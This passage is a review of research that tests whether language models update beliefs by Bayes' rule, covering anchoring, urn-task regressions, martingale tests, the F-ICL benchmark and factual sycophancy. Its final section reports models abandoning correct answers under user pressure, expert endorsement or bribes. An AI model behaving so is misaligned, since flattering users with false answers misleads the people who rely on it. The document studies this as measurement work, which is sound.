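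Fifteen directions are a small sample. If each were an independent coin toss, a model would get 11 or more right, for a score of at least 7, about 6 per cent of the time. With nine models, there is a 42 per cent chance that at least one would reach 7 by luck. Only GPT-5 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick score above 7.

The directions are also not independent, because within each task the two blurring experiments share one baseline and the other three changes share another. If a baseline weight is too low by chance, every comparison with it is more likely to show a rise. In the extreme case where all comparisons with the same baseline agree, the probability of scoring 7 or more by chance is 16 per cent, and the probability of scoring 11 or more is 6 per cent. The two leading scores are therefore suggestive, but the differences among the other seven models mean little.

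Another problem is that a perfectly accurate model would get 15 out of 15 without adjusting to anything. Its answers show no pull towards a prior, so its fitted weight is zero and cannot fall, and the score counts an unchanged weight as correct. This may have inflated the scores of the most accurate models, including GPT-5 Mini's perfect marks on two tasks.

The five changes also differ in how clearly they test the idea. Blurring the image makes the measurement less reliable without changing the prior, as the test requires. Telling a model to behave like a Bayesian observer partly tests whether it follows instructions. A longer history helps an observer locate the centre of the range but doesn't make the stimuli any less spread out. Going from 10 to 20 earlier trials reduces the variance of an ideal observer's forecast by less than 5 per cent, so the expected rise in prior weight is tiny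 and noise could easily reverse it.

### Predicting the size of the shift

Barua and colleagues measured the strength as well as the direction of each source's effect on a model when the model saw that source alone. They used 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that support different answers. For instance, a passage describes the sky as grey while the image shows it as blue. They replaced between 0 and 100 per cent of the passage's words with random ones and blurred the image by six amounts, giving 36 combinations. They tested four small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

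For each question they measured the model's log odds between the two answers with no evidence, with the passage alone, with the image alone and with both. Subtracting the no-evidence figure from each single-source figure gives the evidence from that source. Their prediction for the two together is

log odds = prior + text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence

An observer who treats the sources as independent and applies Bayes' rule gives each a weight of 1. If the prior log odds for "grey" are 0.2, the passage adds 2.0 and the image subtracts 1.5, this observer's final log odds are 0.7, which is a 67 per cent probability of "grey". With a text weight of 0.6 and an image weight of 1, the final log odds are −0.1, so the observer slightly prefers "blue". Barua and colleagues call a model biased when its two weights differ.

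The weights were fitted using only prompts in which at most one source was degraded, then used to predict the answers to new questions in which both were. The predictions had an R² of 0.80 to 0.86 for three of the models and 0.69 for Gemma3. A rule that follows the more confident source scored 0.22 to 0.35 lower, so the models were blending the sources. Fixing both weights at 1 scored 0.14 to 0.32 lower. Letting the effect of one source depend on the other hardly improved the predictions.

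The weights also transferred to other ways of degrading the evidence. Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the image and rewrote the passages to support the answer less strongly while remaining fluent. Weights from the original experiment predicted the new answers almost as well as refitted weights did, with R² differing by at most 0.021. This supports a stable rule much more strongly than a count of directions does.

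Separating weight from evidence also changes how to interpret other researchers' earlier reports of "blind faith in text" among vision-language models. Qwen3.5 leaned towards the text on questions about real-world scenes, even though it gave text only about 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight it gave images. The passages supplied 2.9 times as much evidence as the images, mainly because a passage states its answer outright, so the text still contributed 1.9 times as much after weighting.

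The study does not show that the models respond to noise by the right amount. If blurring an image halves the evidence a model draws from it, the equation uses the halved figure, even if an ideal observer would have reduced it by nine tenths. Barua and colleagues also fitted the weights to the models' answers rather than deriving them from Bayes' rule. They did not vary the prior separately, and Qwen3.5 gave its prior only 0.53 to 0.66 times the weight that the rule requires.

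### Anchoring as a rival explanation

A number can also move an estimate without carrying any information about the answer. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries after a wheel had landed on 10 or 65. Those who saw 65 gave higher estimates. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*.

The formula for prior weight cannot distinguish an anchor from a prior. In the earlier example, a model with a prior mean of 50 answered 62 after a measurement of 70. It would give the same answer if 50 were an arbitrary number that had pulled its estimate down. The prompts in BayesBench contained many numbers that could have had this effect, including earlier stimuli, the model's own answers and, in one condition, a stated range.

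Making the evidence noisier does not show whether a model is weighing a prior by Bayes' rule or anchoring on numbers in the prompt. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that Llama and Qwen models were less susceptible to anchors when they were more confident, whether or not they were right. If blurring an image makes a model less confident, anchoring should therefore increase. The model's estimates would then move towards the numbers in the prompt, which is also what Bayes' rule predicts for a prior.

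Several studies have measured anchoring in language models. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, gave six small, older models a roulette-wheel number and asked whether the true percentage was larger or smaller. The paper compares the probabilities of all 101 answers from 0 to 100 per cent, which can reveal a shift even when the most probable answer stays the same. High anchors usually raised the average answer, but the size of the effect varied widely. The comparison question makes the result harder to interpret, because a model may treat it as a hint that the number is plausible.

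In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) placed a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 factual questions. The sentence contained a number, the anchor. To isolate its effect, they used a control that replaced it with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens, the units of text a model processes. The models chose from nine numeric answers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, low anchors moved the average answer down by 14 per cent of the range of options and high anchors moved it up by 20 per cent. For a question with options from 15 to 49 days, 20 per cent is about seven days. The corresponding shifts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 6 and 2 per cent.

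Larger models may be less susceptible to anchoring. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on a set of anchoring questions they built, and found smaller effects in larger models and in reasoning models. But other researchers found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore the number.

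### A control for anchoring

To separate an anchor from information, an evaluator can keep the number the same and change where it comes from. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did this with 50 factual questions. Each prompt gave a number either 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low, and attributed it to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. The anchoring index is

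index = log(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / log(high number / low number)

An index of 0 means the numbers had no effect, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the numbers. If the true value is 100, the two numbers are 150 and about 67. Estimates of 120 and 83 would give an index of 0.45.

| Model | Random number (95% interval) | Reliable source (95% interval) |
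| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

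GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved nearly halfway towards a number when it came from a reliable source and hardly at all when the same number came from a random generator. Anchoring therefore cannot explain most of the movement in these two models. The results for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b are too noisy to support a conclusion.

An index near zero for the reliable source may be reasonable. The numbers were all wrong, and Jhang points out that a model has good reason to ignore them if it can already answer the question correctly. In a preliminary test, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort could correctly answer 80 per cent of the questions. Invented quantities avoid this problem because there is no correct answer to recall.

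To add this control, a test like BayesBench would need two versions of each prompt. One would give 0.1 to 0.3 as the range of lengths of earlier lines in the same series, and the other would attribute the same two numbers to a random generator. The evaluator would then measure the pull towards that range with clear and blurred images. Suppose blurring raises the pull from 0.25 to 0.55 when the range describes earlier lines. If it also raises the pull from 0.10 to 0.40 when the numbers are random, anchoring can explain the whole increase. If the pull towards the random numbers stays at 0.10, the model is giving more weight to the information about earlier lines when the image is blurred.

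## Testing whether the updates follow Bayes' rule

A wheel with ten equal sections, six marked F and four marked J, selects one of two urns. Urn F contains eight red balls and two blue, and urn J contains two red and eight blue. Someone spins the wheel and draws a red ball from the selected urn. The odds in favour of urn F start at 6 to 4 and the red ball multiplies them by 4, so the ideal answer is 6 to 1, or 86 per cent.

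Suppose a language model answers 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. It may have ignored the wheel, started at even odds and correctly multiplied them by 4, in which case only its prior was wrong. Or it may have started at the correct odds of 6 to 4 but multiplied them by only about 2.7, in which case the error was in its updating. One wrong answer is therefore not enough to show that a model updates incorrectly.

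Evaluators therefore collect many answers and look for a pattern that a wrong prior could not produce. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

### Separate weights for the prior and the evidence

In 1980 the economist David Grether allowed the prior odds and the likelihood ratio to have different weights, a method that economists still use, for instance in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026). On the log-odds scale it becomes a straight-line formula that an evaluator can fit by ordinary regression:

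posterior log odds = c + a × prior log odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Under Bayes' rule, a and b equal 1 and c equals 0. The coefficient b is the evidence weight. The coefficient a differs from the prior weight in earlier sections, which is a share of the answer.

Three prompts are enough to show how the regression works. The last column gives the answers of an imaginary model.

| Wheel sections for F | Red balls in F and in J (of 10) | Ideal answer | Model's answer |
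| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8 and 2 | 80% | 67% |
| 6 | 8 and 2 | 86% | 75% |
| 6 | 9 and 1 | 93% | 82% |

Adding a sixth section for F multiplies the prior odds by 1.5, and the model's odds also rise by a factor of 1.5, from 2 to 3, so the coefficient a is 1. Changing the urns raises the likelihood ratio from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25, but the model's odds rise only from 3 to 4.5. That is a factor of 1.5, the square root of 2.25, so b is 0.5. This model has the right prior but responds too weakly to the ball. If a model leaned towards urn F because the prompt names it first, but was otherwise correct, a and b would both be 1 and c would be positive.

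Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, fitted this regression to language models using the wheel and urns. The benchmark covered 35 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of Llama 2. Sometimes the urns were informative and the wheel was nearly even, and sometimes the reverse. The prompt ended with "0.", so the models had to complete the number at once. All the models gave much more weight to the wheel than to the ball. People in the original experiment weighted the two about equally and gave both less than full weight.

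The seven best-known of these models all did well on the usual measure, accuracy, which Coda-Forno and colleagues defined as one minus the distance from the ideal probability. A model can thus come close to the right answers on average while weighing the prior and the evidence wrongly. Asking five of the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by about 9 per cent.

Other experiments found the opposite imbalance, with models giving too much weight to the evidence. In a diagnostic from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model's strong belief in a scientific hypothesis dropped to 0.51 after it saw contrary results in its prompt, whereas Bayes' rule gave 0.74 for the same prior and evidence. This is a single example, and its prior came from the model's training, while the wheel was part of the prompt. Still, it makes it unsafe to generalise from the urn results that models overweight their priors.

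Current models can do much better when the prompt supplies everything they need. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests models on fictional protein classes. The prompt gives the prior and describes how each laboratory measurement depends on the class, and the model updates its probabilities after each measurement. The paper compares these probabilities with an exact calculation that uses the same prior and measurements, so a wrong prior cannot explain a mismatch. Without extended reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Recent reasoning models calculated the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten measurements. When they could run code, they also came close to the correct posterior on versions that have no exact formula.

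For the newest models, then, the urn test now mostly tests arithmetic. But in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), even large models departed from Bayes' rule when deciding whether to convict a defendant, and they still did so when told to follow it.

### When a weight below 1 is correct

The regression assumes that the model accepts the description in the prompt. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, worked out what happens when the evidence comes through someone else. If a share p of the balls in urn F is red, the same share in urn J is blue, and a reporter names the colour correctly with probability q, then a report of "red" has a likelihood ratio of

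[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]

With p and q both 0.8, the likelihood ratio for the report is 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1, compared with 4 for seeing the ball directly. The logarithm of the first ratio is 54 per cent of the logarithm of the second. An evidence weight of 0.54 would therefore be exactly right for an observer who thinks the reporter is correct four times in five, but it would look like a mistake in a regression that treated the report as a direct observation of the ball.

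A model's update alone doesn't show whether it misjudged the source or combined the evidence incorrectly. To separate these errors, Arnold and colleagues told models from OpenAI and Anthropic nothing about q, the report's reliability, and asked them to state it before updating. The models treated the report as worthless in 13 per cent of sessions when the prompt attributed it only to "another participant". They did so in 77 per cent when the prompt described the reporter as a Black elementary-school boy, and in 17 per cent when it described a white boy. Because the report was identical, this is a failure in judging the source, not in combining the evidence.

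*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that an observer who suspects an experiment may be uninformative can underreact to surprising results in every experiment. No form of distrust in its model makes an observer overreact to surprising results in every experiment. An evidence weight that is always above 1 is therefore stronger evidence of faulty updating than one that is always below 1, which distrust could explain.

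A single coefficient can also hide an asymmetry. The language model in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) updated 2.58 times as much as an ideal observer after advice that opposed its answer, but only 1.1 times as much after advice that supported it. One evidence weight fitted to all the advice would fall between these two values and misdescribe the model's response to both kinds of advice.

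### Using the model's own probabilities

Outside urn and coin problems, nobody knows the right likelihood ratio. An evaluator can instead ask the model for its own prior and likelihoods, combine them by Bayes' rule, and compare the result with the posterior the model reports. This tests only whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model can pass with any prior.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) applied this method to GPT-4o and Claude, and both reported posteriors close to the calculated ones. But 99 per cent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96 per cent of Claude's were infinite, because the models had assigned the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. Bayes' rule then requires certainty whatever the prior, so a model can match the calculated posterior by reporting near-certainty, without combining the prior with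 the evidence.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) used the probabilities that models assign to text, rather than numbers the models report. One item concerns a speaker's favourite author. The paper measured how probable the model found "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as continuations, before and after the speaker says "I prefer reading social observers", and how probable that sentence was after each author's name. If the sentence is three times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, then by Bayes' rule, reading it should triple the model's odds for Austen over Shakespeare.

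Their *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between expected and observed changes in log odds over 6,460 such comparisons. They tested models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters and no post-training. The coefficient rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.91.

A correlation ignores the size of the updates, as did the directional tests in the previous section. A model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. The slope is more informative, and across the models it was only about 0.3 to 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.46, so evidence that should have tripled the odds multiplied them by about 1.65.

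Some of this shortfall may come from measurement, because random error in the expected changes flattens a fitted slope even if the model updates perfectly. If all the scatter came from such error, dividing the slope by the square of the correlation would correct it. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 0.46/0.55, or about 0.84, so the model updates too little even after this generous correction. Urn tasks avoid this problem because the evaluator knows the likelihood ratio exactly.

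The choice of measure also affects conclusions about model size. Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect this was because the earlier test counted errors, which can penalise a model for more confident predictions. Later researchers have used the coefficient for other kinds of belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies it to a simple form of poker, where the likelihoods come from another model's probabilities of betting with each possible card.

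### Following a model through a sequence of flips

Gupta and colleagues compared models with a Bayesian observer one coin flip at a time. They concluded that the errors remaining after the models had seen flips came mainly from poor priors, such as the initial bias towards heads, rather than from faulty updates.

To test the updating itself, they generated 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time and the rest from one that does so 25 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a single coin keeps a running count of heads and tails, starting from the imaginary flips that represent its prior. By the end it has seen about 50 heads and forecasts heads at roughly 50 per cent, although the current rate is 25. The models' forecasts changed much faster. Gupta and colleagues therefore multiplied both counts by a discount γ before adding each new flip:

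heads count ← γ × heads count + (1 if heads, otherwise 0)

tails count ← γ × tails count + (1 if tails, otherwise 0)

forecast of heads = heads count / (heads count + tails count)

With γ = 1, this is the ordinary Bayesian observer. After instruction tuning, the best-fitting γ fell from 0.88 to 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 0.69 to 0.91 for Mistral 7B. It was 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. In a long sequence, the latest flip determines a share 1 − γ of the forecast, which is 12 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning and 53 per cent after.

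These values fit poorly with the conclusion that priors were the main problem. The discount also applies to the prior's imaginary flips, so with γ = 0.88 their counts shrink to 8 per cent of their original size after 20 flips. Forgetting, rather than a biased prior, can therefore explain errors that last to the hundredth flip. With a fair coin, the forecasts of an observer with this discount keep varying around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, however many flips it sees, compared with about 5 points for an observer that counts 100 flips equally. The finding about priors is therefore most convincing for the first few flips.

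Forgetting can also be consistent with Bayes' rule. The coin in this experiment changed, and an observer who considered that possible from the start would be right to give recent flips more weight. Apparent errors in updating may therefore reflect a different prior about how the flips arise. The experiment can show that a model doesn't weight every flip equally, but not that it violates Bayes' rule.

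When Gupta and colleagues ran this task on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, the largest model was often further from the correct rate than the smaller ones. In the same family, Imran and colleagues' coefficient rose with model size, from 0.51 to 0.68. So a larger model can respond more consistently to verbal evidence without getting better at estimating a rate.

### Simulated data should not change the forecast

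Falck and colleagues devised a test that works with any prior. They describe a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a language model to simulate the rest. The simulated results add no new information, since they come entirely from the model and the first 50 results. One simulation might make the drug look better and another worse, but averaged over many simulations, the model's forecast should stay the same. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*.

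Take the observer from earlier whose forecast of heads, after seven heads in eight flips, is 8/10. If it imagines another head, the forecast rises to 9/11, and if it imagines a tail, the forecast falls to 8/11. It imagines a head 80 per cent of the time, so the average is

0.8 × 9/11 + 0.2 × 8/11 = 0.8

Suppose a model put the probability of heads at 80 per cent, then moved to 90 after an imagined head and to 70 after an imagined tail. Weighted by its original estimate, the two updated probabilities would average 86 per cent, so its confidence in heads would have risen on average without any new evidence.

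The property must hold for every Bayesian observer who treats the data as *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Falck and colleagues compared the models with the range of results that a Bayesian observer would produce by chance. After 50 flips, replacing a uniform prior with a strongly lopsided one hardly changed that range, so a prior bias towards heads could not explain a model's failure to show the property.

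The tests used coin flips and numbers from a Gaussian distribution, and covered Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 in some of the tests. Given 50 flips, most models passed when they simulated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent when the models simulated 100 flips. In the Gaussian test with 100 numbers and 50 simulated ones, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 showed deviations in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

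Drift on long paths is weaker evidence against Bayesian updating than failures on short ones. Falck and colleagues note that a model which approximates Bayesian learning may still make an occasional slip, and that slips accumulate. If each simulated flip has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one slip is 22 per cent over 25 flips and 63 per cent over 100. They therefore rely mainly on short paths, where the Gaussian failures are the strongest evidence against Bayesian updating. These failures rule out an exact Bayesian learner of exchangeable data, whatever its prior, and their size also counts against a close approximation.

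Another test is whether the models' uncertainty falls with more data as fast as it would for a Bayesian observer. For such an observer, the spread between simulated futures shrinks as real data accumulate, roughly halving when the amount of data quadruples. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, while the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

### Whether the two coin results conflict

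Gupta and colleagues support a broadly Bayesian description of the models and Falck and colleagues reject it, but their coin results are compatible. Gupta and colleagues gave the models real flips and asked whether the forecasts resembled those of a Bayesian observer, explicitly setting exchangeability aside. Falck and colleagues tested whether the models' own continuations met a strict mathematical requirement. Both found close to Bayesian behaviour on short runs of coin flips. The clearest failures came from longer runs and from Gaussian numbers, which Gupta and colleagues did not test.

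The martingale test also cannot detect the kind of forgetting that Gupta and colleagues found. For example, an observer with γ = 0.5, a heads count of 8 and a tails count of 2 has a forecast for heads of 80 per cent. An imagined head changes the counts to 5 and 1 and the forecast to 83.3 per cent, while an imagined tail changes them to 4 and 2 and the forecast to 66.7 per cent. The weighted average, 0.8 × 83.3 + 0.2 × 66.7, is still 80 per cent. The average equals the original forecast for any γ and any pair of counts.

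But this observer's forecast depends on the order of the evidence. It is 62.5 per cent after a head followed by a tail, and 75 per cent after a tail followed by a head. Passing the martingale test is necessary but not sufficient for a learner of exchangeable data to be Bayesian, so an evaluator should also shuffle the evidence and compare the answers. Filbry and colleagues cite studies in which language models weighted evidence by its position in the prompt, and one in which models were Bayesian only on average over many orderings.

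### Enumerating every short program

The strictest standard specifies the full set of probabilities that a model should give. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, calculated such a standard for a benchmark called F-ICL. They defined a tiny computer with five instructions, which move along a tape of zeros and ones, flip a digit, and start or end a loop. The full standard covers all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions.

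The prior favours short programs, so that a program whose description is three bits longer gets an eighth of the weight. Each example then eliminates the programs that give a different output, and the ideal forecast is

probability of an output = weight of surviving programs that give it / weight of all surviving programs

If only two programs remain and they give different outputs, the shorter program's output has a probability of 8/9, or about 89 per cent, when the other program is three bits longer.

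In one task, a model sees inputs and outputs of a hidden program and predicts the output for a new input. In the other, it sees an output one digit at a time and predicts whether the next symbol is 0, 1 or the end. The score is 1 for matching the ideal probabilities, 0.5 for choosing among the three options at random and 0 for the worst possible predictions.

Ozelim and Zenil tested 105 versions and settings of language models, from less than a billion parameters to frontier systems of mid-2026. Of these, 81 exposed the probabilities needed for a score, and 78 of those scored below 0.5. Yet the best models answered up to 92 per cent of queries correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 86 per cent but scored only 0.33. Larger models were more accurate, but size had no detectable relation to score.

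### How much depends on the chosen prior

A low score does not show that a model updates badly, just as an answer of 80 per cent did not in the urn task, because the model may have started from a different prior. The prompt said that one fixed program had produced the outputs, but it did not describe the computer or the prior. A model that expected programs in Python could therefore update perfectly and still score low. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge this and propose repeating the test with prompts that specify the computer, the prior and the rule for selecting tasks.

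A *universal prior* gives some weight to every pattern that a program can produce. Changing the computer alters those weights by at most a constant factor, so in theory any two such priors lead to the same forecasts with enough data. But the outputs in this test had at most eight digits, and the factor could be as large as the whole range of weights. Extending the reference from programs of six instructions to programs of 13 left 77 of 80 runs below 0.5, although this did not test a different computer.

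The benchmark's reference also predicted its own test data poorly. Ozelim and Zenil had selected outputs of at least three digits, but the reference gave substantial probability to outputs ending sooner. The reference's average loss on the continuation task was 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for random keystrokes, and 39 of 80 runs predicted the data better than the reference did. The end symbol accounted for 89 per cent of the models' distance from the reference. When Ozelim and Zenil scored only the zeros and ones, 69 of 80 runs were still worse than random keystrokes, but the distance was about a third as large. A table of overall output frequencies scored 0.60 without using the examples, so the score is a poor measure of inference.

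Two other results depend less on the prior. Suppose a Bayesian observer initially gives the true program a probability of 1 in 1,024. That program predicts every digit with certainty, so the observer must give the whole output a probability of at least 1 in 1,024, which limits its total surprise to 10 bits. The models' total surprise exceeded 10 bits in 87 per cent of the recorded sequences and 20 bits in 39 per cent. A Bayesian observer could exceed 20 bits only if its prior for the true program were below one in a million. Exceeding 10 bits is weak evidence against Bayesian updating, since guessing evenly among three symbols is also consistent with Bayes' rule and produces 14 bits of surprise over nine positions. Exceeding 20 bits is stronger evidence, but only 8 per cent of sequences do so when the count excludes the end symbol.

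The better evidence comes from tasks that the models solved and then got wrong. The examples contained no noise, so each one could only raise or preserve the probability of the true program. A Bayesian observer may still abandon a correct answer for a while if a wrong program that it prefers still fits the examples. The reference lost a correct answer 46 times and gained one 406 times, and it always recovered from the losses. The models lost a correct answer 6,545 times and gained one 13,702 times. In 24 per cent of the cases where a model had been right at some point, it was wrong after the last example. An unusual prior could produce some of these reversals, but so many lasting losses suggest that models often abandon a rule that still fits.

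### What each test has rejected

The table lists the assumption behind each test and the generation of models the test covers. It omits Bayesian observers fitted to the answers, such as the one for tasks with named variables, because their evidence weight can take any value that fits.

| Test | Assumption | Models | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate weights, immediate answers (Coda-Forno and colleagues) | The model accepts the stated prior and urns | GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 generation | Rejects equal weights; too much weight on the prior |
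| Updating from a given prior (Filbry and colleagues) | The same, with exact likelihoods or a simulation | Recent models, 2026 | Fail without reasoning; exact with reasoning on problems that have a formula |
| Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (Imran and colleagues) | Text probabilities measure belief | GPT-2 to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, up to 15 billion parameters, no post-training | Updates usually go the right way but are too small |
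| Coin flips in sequence (Gupta and colleagues) | One coin with a Beta prior | Small open models of 2023–24 | Rejects equal counting of flips; allows a Bayesian who expects change |
| Martingale test (Falck and colleagues) | Order carries no information; any ordinary prior | GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B | Mostly pass on short coin runs; most fail on Gaussian numbers |
| F-ICL score (Ozelim and Zenil) | The model shares one particular prior over programs | Small open models to GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Rejects a match with that prior, not Bayesian updating in general |

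## Measuring prior strength and responsiveness in sycophancy

A user asks a language model which of two dates is right for a battle, and the model is 90 per cent sure of the earlier one. The user then says that a friend, who gets 80 per cent of such questions right, chose the later date. The friend would choose the later date 80 per cent of the time if it were correct and 20 per cent of the time if it were not, so the friend's choice has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the later date. The model should keep its answer but become less confident, with its odds on the earlier date falling from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of 69 per cent. In log odds, the friend's choice lowers the model's prior of 2.20 by 1.39, to 0.81.

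In this example, the model's prior strength is 2.20, and its responsiveness is how far it moves compared with the ideal shift of 1.39. A model shows *factual sycophancy* when it switches to a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject. It may switch because its prior was weak or because it gave the claim too much weight.

### What a conversation leaves unstated

The right answer depends heavily on how reliable the source is. For a model that starts at 90 per cent on a two-option question, a contrary claim should have these effects:

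| Accuracy of the source | Likelihood ratio against the model's answer | Remaining confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 90% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 79% |
| 80% | 4 | 69% |
| 90% | 9 | 50% |
| 95% | 19 | 32% |

The model should switch answers only if the source's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. But people rarely state their accuracy in conversation. If the model's confidence drops to 50 per cent, it may have treated the source as 90 per cent accurate, or it may have treated the source as 80 per cent accurate and updated too far.

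An observer can still respond sensibly without knowing a source's accuracy. If 50 and 90 per cent seem equally likely, the observer should treat a single claim as if it came from a source with 70 per cent accuracy, and lower their confidence to 79 per cent. However, a language model may guess reliability from the wrong signs. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) cites a finding by Ashkinaze and colleagues that base models, which have had no post-training, give a source's popularity about twice as much weight as its reliability.

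A conversation also does not specify whether claims are independent. If three independent sources with 80 per cent accuracy disagree with the model, its confidence should fall from 90 to 12 per cent. One user who repeats the same claim three times adds almost no evidence after the first, so confidence should stay near 69 per cent.

### The example as an experiment

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, ran an experiment very close to this example. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then gave it the answer of an invented second language model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, from 50 to 100 per cent. Because they had invented the adviser, they could set both freely. They measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities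 it gave the two options, rescaled to match Gemma's actual accuracy.

When the prompt hid the model's first answer, the model switched about half the time at an initial confidence of 77 per cent if the contrary advice had a stated accuracy of 50 per cent. This switching point rose to 92 per cent for advice with 60 per cent accuracy and 96 per cent for advice with 70 per cent accuracy. An ideal observer's switching points would be 50, 60 and 70 per cent.

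Advice that is right half the time carries no information on a two-option question, so the switching point of 77 per cent shows that the model is pulled towards contrary advice regardless of how reliable it is. In the regression with separate weights for prior and evidence, this pull would appear in the constant. The model also reacted too strongly to stated accuracy. As accuracy rose from 50 to 70 per cent, the switching point rose by about 2.0 in log odds, compared with an ideal rise of 0.85.

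When the model could see its first answer, it changed that answer after contrary advice in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence even when the prompt contained no advice, although the answer gave it no new information. After contrary advice, the model's confidence was on average 30 percentage points too low with the answer hidden and 9 points too high with it visible, so the boost from seeing the answer largely offset the overreaction to the advice. A test that always shows the earlier answer, as an ordinary chat does, could therefore fail to show how much the model overreacts to disagreement.

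### Separating the initial preference from the pressure

Many tests of sycophancy produce a single number. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's stated probability rises with the user's. A score of 100 would mean that the model's probability rises point for point with the user's. On one version of the test, scores ranged from 12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 84 for Grok-4-1-fast. A low score could come from a firm prior, little trust in the user, or both.

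De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separated the two in 56 open-weight models with between 0.3 and 32 billion parameters. Each prompt offered a true answer and a plausible false one. They kept only the pairs on which a model preferred the truth without pressure, and only questions that it had answered correctly at least once in 20 attempts without options. Their measure is the log odds of the true answer:

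S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

The *truth margin*, S₀, is the value without pressure. The *margin shift*, ΔS, is the change when someone endorses the false answer. A model flips to the false answer when the push exceeds the margin:

−ΔS > S₀

A model with 90 per cent confidence has a truth margin of 2.2. A push of 1.4 leaves its answer unchanged, and a push of 2.5 flips it. The difference between two models in how far they favour the truth under pressure is the difference in their truth margins plus the difference in their shifts.

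De Marez and colleagues tried 13 manipulations. Eight endorsed the false answer and five were controls that mentioned the user's identity or a reward without endorsing any answer. These are the average flip rates across all the models:

| What the prompt contained | Flip rate |
| --- | --- |
| Endorsement by an expert | 55% |
| Endorsement by a random person | 46% |
| User's belief, at four levels from very unsure to very sure | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
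| Bribe for giving the false answer | 33% |
| Endorsement by a majority | 21% |
| Controls | Below 1% |

The models followed users more often when the users sounded more certain, and they followed experts most of all, as we would expect if they treat claims as evidence. Other results do not fit that interpretation. A bribe is not evidence of which answer is true, but it made the models change their answers in a third of cases. The opinion of a majority should usually count for more than that of one random person, but it had less than half the effect.

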